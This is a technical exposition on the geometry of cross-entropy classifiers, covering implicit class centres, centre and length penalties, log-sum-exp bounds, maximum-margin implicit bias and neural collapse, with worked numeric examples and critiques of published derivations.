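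Soft labels also stop the drift. Beggas notes that the loss has no finite minimiser for a one-hot target, but does have one when the target gives every class some probability. For a target q, the force becomes Σ_k q_k μ_k − Σ_k p_k μ_k. In the example head, a target of 0.9 for class 1 and 0.05 for each of the others makes both margins log 18, or about 2.9, at the minimum. The embedding stops at about (1.45, 0), which again is not its own centre.

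### Does the loss push embeddings away from other centres?

The distances from one embedding z to several class centres cannot change independently, since they all depend on z. Cross-entropy is often described as pushing embeddings away from the centres of the wrong classes. Oursland describes a descent step this way, with each wrong class's distance increasing in proportion to its probability, which would be correct if the distances could change independently.

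Suppose a class-1 embedding lies at (−3, −1), on the far side of the class-3 centre at (−1, −1). Its probabilities are 0.002 for class 1, 0.119 for class 2 and 0.879 for class 3, and the force on it is about (2.00, −0.24). A unit step moves it to (−1.00, −1.24), which reduces its distance from the centre of class 3, the wrongly predicted class, from 2 to 0.24. The loss still falls, from 6.13 to 2.21, because the distance to the correct centre falls from 4 to 2.02 and the difference between the two squared distances, on which the loss depends, shrinks from 12 to 4.

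The account is right about relative distance, except that an individual margin can fall. A small step along f raises the probability-weighted sum of the margins in proportion to ‖f‖². In the five-class example, a middle-class embedding at (1.5, 0) moves left, away from the centre at (2, 0), and its margin against the class at (−2, 0) gets smaller. This can't happen with two classes.

Singh and colleagues make the stronger claim that embeddings should lie far from the other centres. They reach it after dropping D_y from the loss, which leaves log Σ_{c≠y} exp(−½D_c). At (−3, −1), descending that expression would raise the true loss, because it would move the embedding along (−2.00, −0.24), further from its own centre and deeper into the region of class 3.

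### Does the loss pull embeddings onto their own centre?

Singh and colleagues also argue that once the boundaries have settled, the loss still pulls embeddings towards their own centre, and that the centres therefore become the class means over time. The first claim does not follow from the loss, because the force on an embedding at its centre is usually not zero, and an embedding beyond the centre can move further away.

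A more general objection is that when d is larger than C − 1, all the centres can slide sideways together without changing the force, which depends only on the differences between centres. This moves the embedding's own centre, so the force can't always point at it.

Cross-entropy draws embeddings of the same class towards each other. With the head fixed, the loss is a convex function of z, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line segment joining two of its points. Two points that follow continuous gradient descent on the same convex function never get farther apart. In the example, class-1 embeddings that start at (1, −1) and (1.5, 0.5) are 1.58 apart, and after 1,000 units of time they are about 0.65 apart, although both have moved away from the class-1 centre. But any separation at right angles to all the differences between centres remains, because the gradient has no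 component in those directions.

### Adding the missing pull

Researchers who needed compact classes have added a loss term to encourage compactness. The best-known early example is the centre loss, introduced by Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*. A face recognition system has to compare photographs of people who weren't in the training set, so it discards the head and compares embeddings directly. Separating classes with the head's boundaries is not enough for this, because two photographs of one person can lie far apart within the same region.

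Wen and colleagues showed the problem by training a network with two-dimensional embeddings on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With cross-entropy alone, the ten digits separated but each remained widely spread. They then trained on the sum

L + (λ/2)‖z − c_y‖²

where c_y is a running estimate of the mean embedding of class y. Each batch of training images moves c_y part of the way towards the average of that class's embeddings in the batch. The added force is −λ(z − c_y), a true spring, in which z does not cancel.

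For face recognition, they trained one architecture with three losses on 0.7 million photographs of 17,189 people, and tested the resulting models on Labeled Faces in the Wild (pairs of photographs) and YouTube Faces (pairs of videos). To test identification, they retrained the models on 0.49 million images and used MegaFace, where a model must find the matching photograph among a million others.

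| Training loss | Labeled Faces in the Wild | YouTube Faces | MegaFace identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 97.37% | 91.1% | 41.9% |
| With contrastive loss | 99.10% | 93.8% | 57.2% |
| With centre loss | 99.28% | 94.9% | 65.2% |

The gains over cross-entropy alone are large, particularly on MegaFace, which suggests that cross-entropy left the classes too spread out for this use. The gain over the contrastive loss, an older alternative that acts on pairs of images, is small on Labeled Faces in the Wild.

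Centre loss pulls each embedding towards an estimated class mean, c_y, not towards an implicit centre. If c_y equals the class mean exactly, the forces that centre loss adds to the embeddings of a class sum to zero. They reduce the spread around the mean but do not hold the mean in place, so the whole class can keep drifting outwards. Centre loss also cannot replace cross-entropy because, as Wen and colleagues point out, all embeddings and centres shrink to zero under centre loss alone.

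*Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification* (2018) builds the classifier itself from distances to learned Gaussian means. Because correct classification alone lets an embedding lie far from its class centroid, the method adds a penalty equal to the negative log-likelihood of the embedding under its own class's Gaussian. With unit variance this is ½D_y plus a constant, so a penalty of weight λ adds the force λ(μ_y − z), and the pull is now towards the centre that the classifier uses. For fixed centres the resting point satisfies

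z = μ_y + f/λ

so the embedding stops beyond its centre by an amount that shrinks as λ grows. In the example head with λ = 0.5, it stops at about (1.31, −1.03).

The follow-up, *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020), uses the likelihood under the whole mixture of Gaussians instead. The cross-entropy is −log p(y | z) and the penalty is −log p(z), so at λ = 1 they sum to the negative log of the joint density. With equal priors and unit variances, this is ½D_y plus a constant. The force on the embedding is then exactly μ_y − z, which is zero at its own class centre. The other classes no longer affect the embedding, and if the centres can also move, nothing stops all classes from merging at one point. A λ between 0 and 1 keeps some of the push away from the other centres.

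Yang and colleagues fixed the head's weight vectors at equal lengths and equal, maximally wide angles, and replaced cross-entropy with a squared loss whose gradient has a pull but no push. They dropped the push because it can point away from the best position, as it does when one competing class is much more probable than the rest. The pull still acts along w_y, so the loss's target or a length limit has to set the embedding's scale.

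### Penalising length

A penalty (λ/2)‖z‖² on the length of the embedding adds the force −λz. The total loss then has exactly one minimum, where

z = f/λ

and the outward drift ends there. For the example head with λ = 0.1, the minimum for class 1 is at about (1.45, −0.43). A smaller λ puts it further out. No value of λ places it on the class-1 centre, because the force there, (0.27, −0.03), isn't parallel to (1, −1).

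So a length penalty pulls an embedding towards the origin, not towards the centre of its own class, μ_y. The minimum of the penalised loss can still be at μ_y if the centres are symmetric, meaning that they sum to zero, have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles. At any point on the line from the origin through μ_y, the competing classes are then equally probable, and f points along μ_y. The minimum is therefore on that line, and one value of λ puts it at μ_y. Regularised training on balanced classes tends to produce such symmetry.

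Some penalties set a target length instead. Kanavalau and colleagues add λ(r − s)², where r is the root-mean-square size of the embedding's entries and s is a fixed target. This penalty pushes the embedding directly towards the origin when r is above s, and directly away from it when r is below s. They needed the penalty because they were removing normalisation layers from transformers. The final normalisation layer divides the embedding by its size, so the embedding's length doesn't affect the logits, and they prove that the radial part of the gradient is then zero.

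The experiments tested this on language models of 1 to 30 million parameters, trained on simple stories. Without the final normalisation, the logits grew rapidly. The target-length penalty largely suppressed this growth, and the models without any normalisation had a final validation loss 0.8% to 1.8% above the standard models'. These results are evidence that the outward drift occurs in real networks, at least small ones, and not only for free embeddings.

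*Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) reports that embeddings grew much longer early in training on a small algorithmic task, while the network trained without a length penalty was still memorising its examples. A penalty with target length √d opposed this growth. The periodic structure associated with a general solution appeared at epoch 2,460 with the penalty and at epoch 34,200 without it. This result shows the effect of controlling length on one kind of task, but does not show that embeddings moved closer to any centre.

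### From a free embedding to a network

A real network doesn't move its embeddings one by one. It changes its parameters, and every embedding moves as a result. Let J_i be the matrix of derivatives of embedding z_i with respect to the parameters of all the layers before the head. One small gradient step of size η, on the sum of the losses, moves embedding i by approximately

Δz_i = η Σ_j J_i J_jᵀ f_j

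where f_j is the force on the embedding of example j. A free embedding corresponds to J_i J_jᵀ being the identity matrix for i = j and zero otherwise. In a network, the matrix for i = j can stretch and rotate the force, though by no more than 90 degrees, and the other matrices carry forces over from other examples.

Forces from other examples can outweigh the force from an embedding's own example. In the extreme case, two identical images have different labels, 1 and 2, and share an embedding, here at (1.5, 0.5). The forces are (0.31, −0.23) for label 1 and (−1.69, 1.77) for label 2. Their sum is (−1.38, 1.54), so the embedding moves towards class 2, and the loss on the example with label 1 rises. Similar images with different labels interact in the same way, but less strongly.

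Sharing parameters across inputs can also be useful. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes a method for adapting a trained classifier to new conditions while it is in use. The method computes its losses only on embeddings selected as reliable, and one of these losses is a one-sided penalty that pulls in embeddings lying too far out. The losses update normalisation parameters that all inputs share, so the other embeddings move as well.

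A ReLU before the head restricts the motion further. It prevents embeddings from reaching centres with negative coordinates, and it blocks any part of the force that would push a coordinate below zero. In the example, the downward component of the force on a class-1 embedding would have no effect once the embedding's second coordinate was zero.

Finally, the head changes along with the embeddings. The descent direction for the correct class's weight vector is (1 − p_y)z, and for a competing class it is −p_c z. Each example moves the correct weight vector in the direction of its embedding and the others in the opposite direction, and the implicit centres move with them. Ji and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, without weight decay on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The spread of embeddings within each class still fell relative to their overall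 spread, and the class means and weight vectors became more closely aligned. The class means and the head can therefore align when both can move, even though the loss doesn't pull embeddings onto a fixed centre.

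## Replacing the sum over competing classes with a maximum

The exact loss, log(1 + Σ_{c≠y} exp(−g_c)), has one term for each competing class. Small differences between margins become large differences between their exponentials, so the term for the nearest competing centre often outweighs the others. Keeping only that term gives a simpler loss, and a standard inequality bounds the difference between the two losses.

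### The log-sum-exp bound

Take n numbers x_1, …, x_n and let M be the largest. Then

M ≤ log Σ_i exp(x_i) ≤ M + log n

The sum contains the term exp(M) and all its other terms are positive, so it is at least exp(M). None of the n terms exceeds exp(M), so the sum is at most n·exp(M). Taking logarithms gives both inequalities.

The gap between the log of the sum and M is exactly −log q, where q is the fraction of the sum that comes from the largest term, exp(M). It is close to zero when one term dominates and reaches log n when all n numbers are equal.

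Applying the bound to s·x_i, for any factor s > 0, and dividing by s gives

M ≤ (1/s) log Σ_i exp(s·x_i) ≤ M + (log n)/s

*Scaling DPPs for RAG* (2026) contains a short proof of this version and credits the inequality to Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook on convex optimisation. The error shrinks as s grows.

The function log Σ exp(x_i) is a smooth substitute for the maximum of n numbers, which has a kink wherever the largest numbers tie. *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (Samakhoana and Grimmer, 2025) shows that any convex function that is equally smooth and never falls below the maximum must exceed it somewhere by about 0.81 log n when n is large. Other substitutes of this kind therefore can't do much better, and their gap must also grow with log n.

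### A hinge on the nearest competing centre

The 1 inside the exact loss is exp(0), so with equal offsets the loss is the log of a sum of C exponentials, with exponents 0 and −g_c for each competing class. The bound gives

H ≤ L ≤ H + log C, where H = max(0, max_{c≠y} −g_c)

The function H is a hinge that is zero when no margin is negative and increases linearly as the most negative margin decreases. In terms of distances, H is half the amount by which D_y exceeds the smallest squared distance from the embedding to any centre. If the offsets are unequal, the same bounds hold when each margin includes its constant a_y − a_c.

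The largest exponential's fraction of the sum is the largest class probability, p_max, so the error has an exact form:

L = H − log p_max

The error is the same whichever class is correct. In the running example, the embedding (1.5, 0.5) has squared distances 2.5, 6.5 and 8.5 to the three centres, and p_max is 0.844. If its label is 1, both margins are positive, so the hinge is 0 and the loss is 0.170. If its label is 2, the margin against class 1 is −2, so the hinge is 2 and the loss is 2.170. In both cases the loss exceeds the hinge by −log 0.844, or 0.170, well below the limit of log 3 ≈ 1.10. The error reaches log 3 at the origin, which is equally far from all three centres.

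So the hinge is a good approximation for an embedding that lies well inside the wrong region. For a correctly classified embedding the hinge is zero, so the approximation error equals the whole loss. The same is true of the forces. With label 2, the hinge force on the embedding (1.5, 0.5) is μ_2 − μ_1 = (−2, 2), close to the cross-entropy force of (−1.69, 1.77). With label 1, the hinge force is zero, while the cross-entropy force is (0.31, −0.23). A network that minimised the hinge would stop moving an embedding once it entered the right region, so the outward drift comes entirely from the part of the loss that the hinge omits.

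Support vector machines use a similar loss, but require the correct logit to exceed the others by a fixed amount, usually 1. *Smooth Loss Functions for Deep Top-k Classification* (2018) derives cross-entropy from that loss by replacing the maximum with a log-sum-exp, then shrinking the required amount to zero.

### A published shortcut

Singh and colleagues also use a maximum, but they apply it to the expression they get by dropping D_y from the loss:

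log Σ_{c≠y} exp(−½D_c)

They treat this expression as equal to the loss and approximate it by the largest −½D_c among the competing classes. They conclude from this that embeddings should lie far from the centres of other classes, and they base their score for choosing pretrained models on that conclusion.

The two are not equal. Expanding −log p_y in full gives

L = ½D_y + log Σ_k exp(−½D_k)

where the sum runs over all C classes. Besides ½D_y, the shortcut omits the correct class from the sum, which is the same as dropping the 1 from the exact loss. The table compares the expressions at (1.5, 0.5) for each possible label.

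| Label | Loss | Hinge | Shortcut, sum | Shortcut, maximum | ½D_y + shortcut sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.170 | 0 | −2.94 | −3.25 | −1.69 |
| 2 | 2.170 | 2 | −1.20 | −1.25 | 2.05 |
| 3 | 3.170 | 3 | −1.12 | −1.25 | 3.13 |

Cross-entropy is never negative, but the shortcut is negative for all three labels. The shortcut's maximum form also gives labels 2 and 3 the same value, because class 1 has the nearest competing centre in both cases. The true losses differ by 1, since the embedding is further from centre 3 than from centre 2.

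Another problem is that the shortcut has no definite value for a given head and embedding when d is larger than C − 1, unless we fix the position of the centres. The centres can all shift together in a direction perpendicular to the differences between them without changing the loss. If they start level with the embedding in that direction and shift by a distance t, every squared distance from the embedding to a centre rises by t² and the shortcut falls by ½t².

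The last column of the table shows how to repair the shortcut. Call that quantity S:

S = ½D_y + log Σ_{c≠y} exp(−½D_c) = log Σ_{c≠y} exp(−g_c)

The exact loss is L = log(1 + exp(S)). When S is large and positive, the 1 hardly matters and L ≈ S, as for label 3. When S is very negative, L is close to exp(S), so log L ≈ S. For label 1, log L is −1.77 and S is −1.69.

So for a well-classified example, the repaired expression approximates the logarithm of the loss, log L. The published shortcut equals S − ½D_y, so it also approximates log L if the embedding is close to its own centre. For a class-1 embedding at its centre, (1, −1), the shortcut gives −1.87 with the sum and −2 with the maximum, and log L is −1.95.

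With that reading, the conclusion about distant centres still holds. The loss on an embedding at its own centre depends only on the distances from that centre to the others, and it falls as those distances grow. But training on cross-entropy alone does not keep embeddings near their centres. At (5, −5), further out along the same line, log L is about −10 but the shortcut gives −26, and the difference of 16 is ½D_y. The shortcut is therefore safe for comparing two embeddings, or two networks, only when the embeddings' distances to their own centres are small or similar.

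### What scale changes

Suppose a factor s multiplies every logit. In the distance form this is the same as keeping the centres where they are and weighting all squared distances by s, the role that β played earlier. Every margin becomes s·g_c, and the scaled version of the bound gives

H ≤ (1/s) log(1 + Σ_{c≠y} exp(−s·g_c)) ≤ H + (log C)/s

The loss per unit of scale therefore approaches the hinge. The table shows this for the embedding (1.5, 0.5), and its last column gives the nearest competitor's share of the sum Σ exp(−s·g_c).

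| Factor s | Loss, label 1 | Loss, label 2 | Loss ÷ s, label 2 | Nearest competitor's share, label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.170 | 2.170 | 2.170 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.021 | 4.021 | 2.010 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 10.000 | 2.000 | 99.3% |

The predicted class is the same in every row. Beggas separates a vector of logits, shifted so that they sum to zero, into a direction, which determines the predicted class, and a length, which determines how concentrated the probabilities are. Lengthening the vector makes wrong predictions more confident as well as correct ones, so the loss for label 2 grows in proportion to s.

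A large scale also confines the gradient to a few classes. *Smooth Loss Functions for Deep Top-k Classification* varies the temperature, 1/s, in a smoothed loss for top-5 classification, where a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores. For an image network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a higher temperature gave a gradient that carried information about more labels, and this helped training.

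### From cross-entropy to the maximum margin

The hinge is zero for every classifier that gets all the training examples right, so it can't explain which of them training tends to produce, but the logarithm of the loss can. If a head classifies every training example correctly and its logits are multiplied by a large s, the total loss is close to a sum of exponentials exp(−s·g), with one term for each pair of a training example and a competing class, where g is the margin for that pair. With N examples there are N(C − 1) terms, so the log of the total loss is approximately −s·g_min plus at most log(N(C − 1)), where g_min is the smallest margin in the training set.

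That last amount doesn't grow with s, so if two heads have weights of equal length, the one with the larger minimum margin has the lower loss once the scale is large enough.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent finds this classifier without any instruction to do so. Their multi-class theorem covers a head without biases, trained on fixed embeddings that some linear head can classify perfectly. For almost every such dataset, and any small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

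w_c(t) = ŵ_c log t + a bounded remainder

The vectors ŵ_c solve the multi-class support vector machine, which means they have the smallest total squared length that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 against every competing class. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, come to dominate the gradient (see the table above), so they alone determine the direction in which the weights end up pointing.

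The six training embeddings from the nearest-mean example gave a nearest-mean boundary of 2x + y = 8. Their maximum-margin boundary is 3x + y = 10, which depends only on (2, 0) and (1, 3) from class A and (4, 2) from class B. Moving class B's embedding at (5, 5) to (8, 8) shifts the mean of class B and therefore the nearest-mean boundary, but does not change the maximum-margin boundary. The nearest-mean rule assigns the point (3, 1.5) to A, while the maximum-margin head assigns it to B.

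This example needs a bias, and Soudry and colleagues point out that a trainable bias changes the problem slightly, because gradient descent also keeps the squared biases small, which a standard support vector machine doesn't do. For these six points, both problems have the same solution. So if the embeddings are frozen, long training moves the head towards the maximum margin, and nothing makes its implicit centres approach the class means.

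The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/log t, so halving the gap requires roughly squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The validation loss rose because an example that stays on the wrong side of a boundary has a loss of about s times its hinge, and s keeps growing. A few such examples can raise the average loss even while the number of errors falls.

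*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the theorem from a linear head with fixed embeddings to networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor, such as ReLU networks without biases. Once the training loss is below a threshold, a smoothed version of the margin, divided by the appropriate power of the parameters' length, never decreases. The parameters' direction approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but these points may not reach the maximum because the problem is no longer convex.

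Lyu and Li tested this on MNIST. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012.

The optimiser determines which margin grows. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, prove that for multi-class cross-entropy on fixed embeddings, the widely used optimiser Adam maximises the margin relative to the largest entry of the weight matrix. Gradient descent maximises it relative to the matrix's Euclidean length. The proof for Adam leaves out a small constant that practical versions include to avoid division by zero. In their experiments with the constant, the classifier moved towards the largest-entry margin at first, then towards the Euclidean one after unrealistically long training.

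*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the analysis to deep networks trained with Adam or with Muon, a newer optimiser. It covers two-class problems and smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and it assumes that the direction of the parameters converges. The proof applies the log-sum-exp bound to the sum over training examples. With m examples, the smoothed margin differs from the true one by at most a multiple of log m divided by a power of the parameters' length, so the difference goes to zero as that length goes to infinity.

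In all these results, the scale grows because nothing limits it. Soudry and colleagues note that with a fixed penalty on the weights, the minimiser is generally not the maximum-margin classifier and approaches it only as the penalty shrinks to zero.

A designer can also set the scale directly. Face recognition systems often give embeddings and weight vectors unit length and divide the logits by a temperature τ, for instance 1/30. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, prove what happens in a model where the embeddings are free unit vectors. As τ goes to zero, the arrangements that minimise cross-entropy approach arrangements that minimise

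max over all examples i and competing classes c of (w_c − w_{y_i})·z_i

which is the same as maximising the smallest margin in the training set. They use this "HardMax" problem to analyse cross-entropy and do not propose training with it. In their experiments with 100 classes and 10-dimensional embeddings, a small temperature was necessary both for the geometry that the HardMax problem predicts and for high test accuracy.

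### When all competitors are equally far away

The maximum is least accurate when competing classes tie. If all C − 1 competing centres are at the same distance from the embedding, with a common margin g, then

log Σ_{c≠y} exp(−g_c) = −g + log(C − 1)

and the maximum alone gives −g. Take ten classes and logits of 10 for the correct class and −10/9 for each of the others, so that the common margin is 11.11. Then log L is −8.91, against −11.11 from the maximum. The difference is log 9, or 2.20, which means that the true loss is nine times the loss from a single competitor. With 1,000 classes the factor would be 999.

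This error does not change which logits are best. Beggas proves that, among all logit vectors whose entries sum to zero and whose length is ρ, exactly one minimises cross-entropy. It gives the correct class the logit ρ√((C − 1)/C) and makes all the competing logits equal.

The same vector is also the unique minimiser for the maximum. Since the logits sum to zero, the competing logits average −ℓ_y/(C − 1), and the largest of them is at least that average. For the class c with the largest competing logit, −g_c is therefore at least −ℓ_y·C/(C − 1). A logit vector of length ρ has ℓ_y of at most ρ√((C − 1)/C), so −g_c is at least −ρ√(C/(C − 1)). Both bounds are reached only when the competing logits are equal and ℓ_y is as large as possible. The ten-class example is this optimum for ρ = 10.54.

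Away from the optimum, the loss can change while the maximum stays the same. If one of the nine competitors stays at a margin of 11.11 and the other eight move out to 20, the maximum is still −11.11, but the loss falls from 0.000135 to 0.000015. Starting from the optimum, where the competitors are tied, this move requires longer logits, so it can't happen at a fixed length. Under neural collapse the class means are all equally far apart, so the maximum is least accurate there as an estimate of the loss, even though the same arrangement is optimal for both.

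## Neural collapse and the nearest-class-mean rule

If only the head trains, cross-entropy moves it towards the maximum-margin classifier, which can differ from the nearest-class-mean rule. Papyan and colleagues found that when the embeddings and the head train together for long enough, the head's decisions approach the nearest-class-mean rule, even though cross-entropy does not pull embeddings onto fixed centres. They called this regularity and three others that appear with it neural collapse.

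### The discovery study

Papyan, Han and Donoho trained image classifiers on seven datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. To give every class in a dataset the same number of training images, they cut MNIST to 5,000 images per class, SVHN to 4,600 and ImageNet to 600.

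The networks came from three convolutional families, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, with a depth chosen for each dataset. The team tried 25 learning rates (10 for ImageNet) for each of the 21 combinations of dataset and family, training 480 models in total. From each combination they kept the model with the lowest test error at the last epoch, so the measurements describe 21 selected networks.

Training minimised cross-entropy by stochastic gradient descent with momentum for 350 epochs, or 300 for ImageNet. It used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, of strength 0.0005 (0.0001 for ImageNet). It did not use data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images.

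The terminal phase of training begins when the training error reaches zero. Mislabelled images in several of the datasets can keep a network from reaching 100% training accuracy, so the team marked the start of the phase at 99.9%, and at 99.6% for ImageNet.

### The four properties and their measures

At intervals during training, Papyan and colleagues computed the embeddings z of all training images, the class means m_c and the global mean m_G. The matrix Σ_W is the average of (z − m_y)(z − m_y)ᵀ over the training examples and describes the spread within classes. The matrix Σ_B is the average of (m_c − m_G)(m_c − m_G)ᵀ over the classes and describes the spread between them.

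| Property | Claim | Measure | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Embeddings shrink to their class means | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C | Training |
| NC2 | The centred means m_c − m_G form a simplex ETF | Variation in their lengths, variation in their pairwise cosines, and average distance of the cosines from −1/(C − 1) | Training |
| NC3 | The head's weights align with the centred means | ‖W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖‖² | Training |
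| NC4 | The head's decisions match the nearest-class-mean rule | Share of examples on which the two disagree | Test embeddings, training means |

In the NC3 measure, the columns of W are the weight vectors and the columns of M are the centred means. Dividing each matrix by its norm removes the scale its columns share. The team also applied the NC2 measures to the weight vectors.

A simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF, consists of C equally long vectors with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between every pair. Two such vectors point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With 1,000 classes the angle is 90.06 degrees. C vectors cannot all be further apart than this. If the vectors have length 1, the squared length of their sum is C plus the sum of the cosines over all C(C − 1) ordered pairs. It can't be negative, so the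 average cosine is at least −1/(C − 1), with equality only when the vectors sum to zero. Centred class means always sum to zero, so if they are equally long, their average cosine is −1/(C − 1). Under NC2, every pair also has the same cosine.

In the NC1 measure, † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B in the directions that separate the class means and is zero in all others. If the centred means form a simplex ETF with vectors of length L, the measure equals (C − 1)/C times the average squared distance of embeddings from their class mean along these directions, divided by L². With ten classes, a value of 0.01 means a typical embedding lies about a tenth of L from its class mean along these directions. The measure excludes spread perpendicular to them, which the cross-entropy force does not reduce either.

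### What the measurements showed

Papyan and colleagues report that all these measures fall during training and keep falling well into the terminal phase. The weights and the centred means approach the same simplex ETF, up to scale, and the disagreement between the head and the nearest-class-mean rule on test images tends to zero. The paper plots these trends but gives no final values.

The size of the fall in NC1 differs greatly between datasets. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, read values off the original plots of about 0.0001 for MNIST, the easiest dataset, and above 1 for ImageNet. On ImageNet, the spread within classes shrank during training but remained as large as the distances between the class means.

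In 18 of the 21 networks, test accuracy rose between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch. The median change across all 21 was +0.35 percentage points. Accuracy fell by up to 2.7 points for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for the ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet. The networks also became harder to fool with small changes to an image, mostly during the terminal phase.

### Deriving the nearest-class-mean rule

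NC4 follows from the alignment of the weights, the equal lengths of the centred means and a condition on the biases. Suppose that w_c = α(m_c − m_G) for some α > 0. Writing z as m_G + (z − m_G) turns the logit into

ℓ_c = α(m_c − m_G)·(z − m_G) + (b_c + w_c·m_G)

Completing the square, as in the distance identity, gives

ℓ_c = −(α/2)‖z − m_c‖² + (α/2)‖z − m_G‖² + (α/2)‖m_c − m_G‖² + (b_c + w_c·m_G)

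The second term is the same for every class, and so is the third if the centred means are equally long. If b_c + w_c·m_G is also the same for every class, only the first term differs between classes, so the class with the nearest mean has the largest logit. This holds for every embedding z and doesn't require the equal angles in NC2 or the shrinking spread in NC1.

### The condition on the biases

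NC1 to NC3 place no restriction on the biases, and writers often don't state the condition on them. For example, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) tracks neural collapse with eight measures, none of which involves the biases. It omits NC4 on the grounds that NC4 is "a behavioral consequence" of the geometry.

The two-class example shows that the head can depart from the nearest-class-mean rule even when NC1, NC2 and NC3 hold exactly. The class means are (1, 1) and (5, 3), so m_G is (3, 2) and the centred means are (−2, −1) and (2, 1). Suppose every training embedding lies on its class mean and the weights equal the centred means, so that all three properties hold. The condition requires the bias of class A to exceed that of class B by 16, which puts the boundary at 2x + y = 8. If the difference is 12, the boundary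 is 2x + y = 6. The head still classifies all the training data correctly, but it assigns the embedding (2, 3) to B, although the mean of A is nearer.

For squared-error training, Papyan and colleagues derive the condition. They start from a formula that Webb and Lowe published in 1990 for the head that minimises squared error on fixed embeddings. If those embeddings satisfy NC1 and NC2, the best weights are proportional to the centred means and the best biases are

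b_c = 1/C − w_c·m_G

so that b_c + w_c·m_G equals 1/C for every class.

Their theorem for cross-entropy has a gap here. It relies on the maximum-margin result of Soudry and colleagues, which covers heads without biases, and the proof replaces each collapsed embedding m_c with m_c − m_G. Without biases, this replacement changes the problem unless m_G is perpendicular to the differences between class means. In the two-class example, the maximum-margin head without biases has weights (−1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5). These are not parallel to the centred means, so NC3 fails. NC4 also fails, because the head assigns the point (3, 1) to B although the mean of A is nearer.

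The gap closes if the class means have equal length before centring as well as after. ReLU networks may come close to this. If no unit is active for more than one class, the class means are at right angles to each other, and if they also have equal length, they form a simplex ETF once centred. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, found some movement towards this pattern. By the end of training, 24% to 56% of the units in the last hidden layer, depending on the dataset, were inactive on every training image of a given class. Most of these units were still active for other classes.

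### Class means as implicit centres

The derivation is a special case of the distance identity. With scale β = α and shift v = m_G, the implicit centres w_c/β + v become

μ_c = (m_c − m_G) + m_G = m_c

which are the class means. The offsets are a_c = b_c + (α/2)‖m_c‖². Equal centred lengths and the condition on the biases make them equal, and the probabilities become

p_c = exp(−(α/2)‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_k exp(−(α/2)‖z − m_k‖²)

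Take three classes with means (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Their global mean is (⅔, ⅔, ⅔). With α = 1.5, the weights are (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), and zero biases satisfy the condition. The embedding (1.5, 0.5, 0) has logits 2.5, −0.5 and −2 and probabilities 0.943, 0.047 and 0.010. Each row of the table describes the same head.

| β | v | Centre of class 1 | Squared distances to the three centres |
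|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (3, 0, 0) | 2.5, 8.5, 11.5 |
| 1.5 | (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) | (2, 0, 0) | 0.5, 4.5, 6.5 |
| 3 | (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) | (4/3, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.17, 2.17, 3.17 |

All three rows give the same probabilities, but only the middle row matches the averages of the training embeddings. Under neural collapse, the class means are one of the infinitely many sets of centres that give the same probabilities.

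### Why the distance identity does not establish NC4

Implicit centres exist before any training, so they can't explain why the head comes to agree with the nearest-class-mean rule. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using squared error rather than cross-entropy. Before training, a random head with 4,096 inputs and at most 100 classes has, with probability one, implicit centres with equal offsets, so it is already an exact nearest-centre classifier. Yet it disagreed with the nearest-class-mean rule on about 90% of the training images, as two unrelated rules would with ten classes. By the end of training, the disagreement was below 0.1%. The distance identity held throughout, while the class means moved relative to the head's boundaries.

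Most of that fall follows from accuracy alone, because Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto measured it on training data. When the head and the nearest-class-mean rule both classify an example correctly, they agree, so the share of training examples on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If every embedding lies on its own class mean, the nearest-class-mean rule makes no errors, and the disagreement equals the head's training error.

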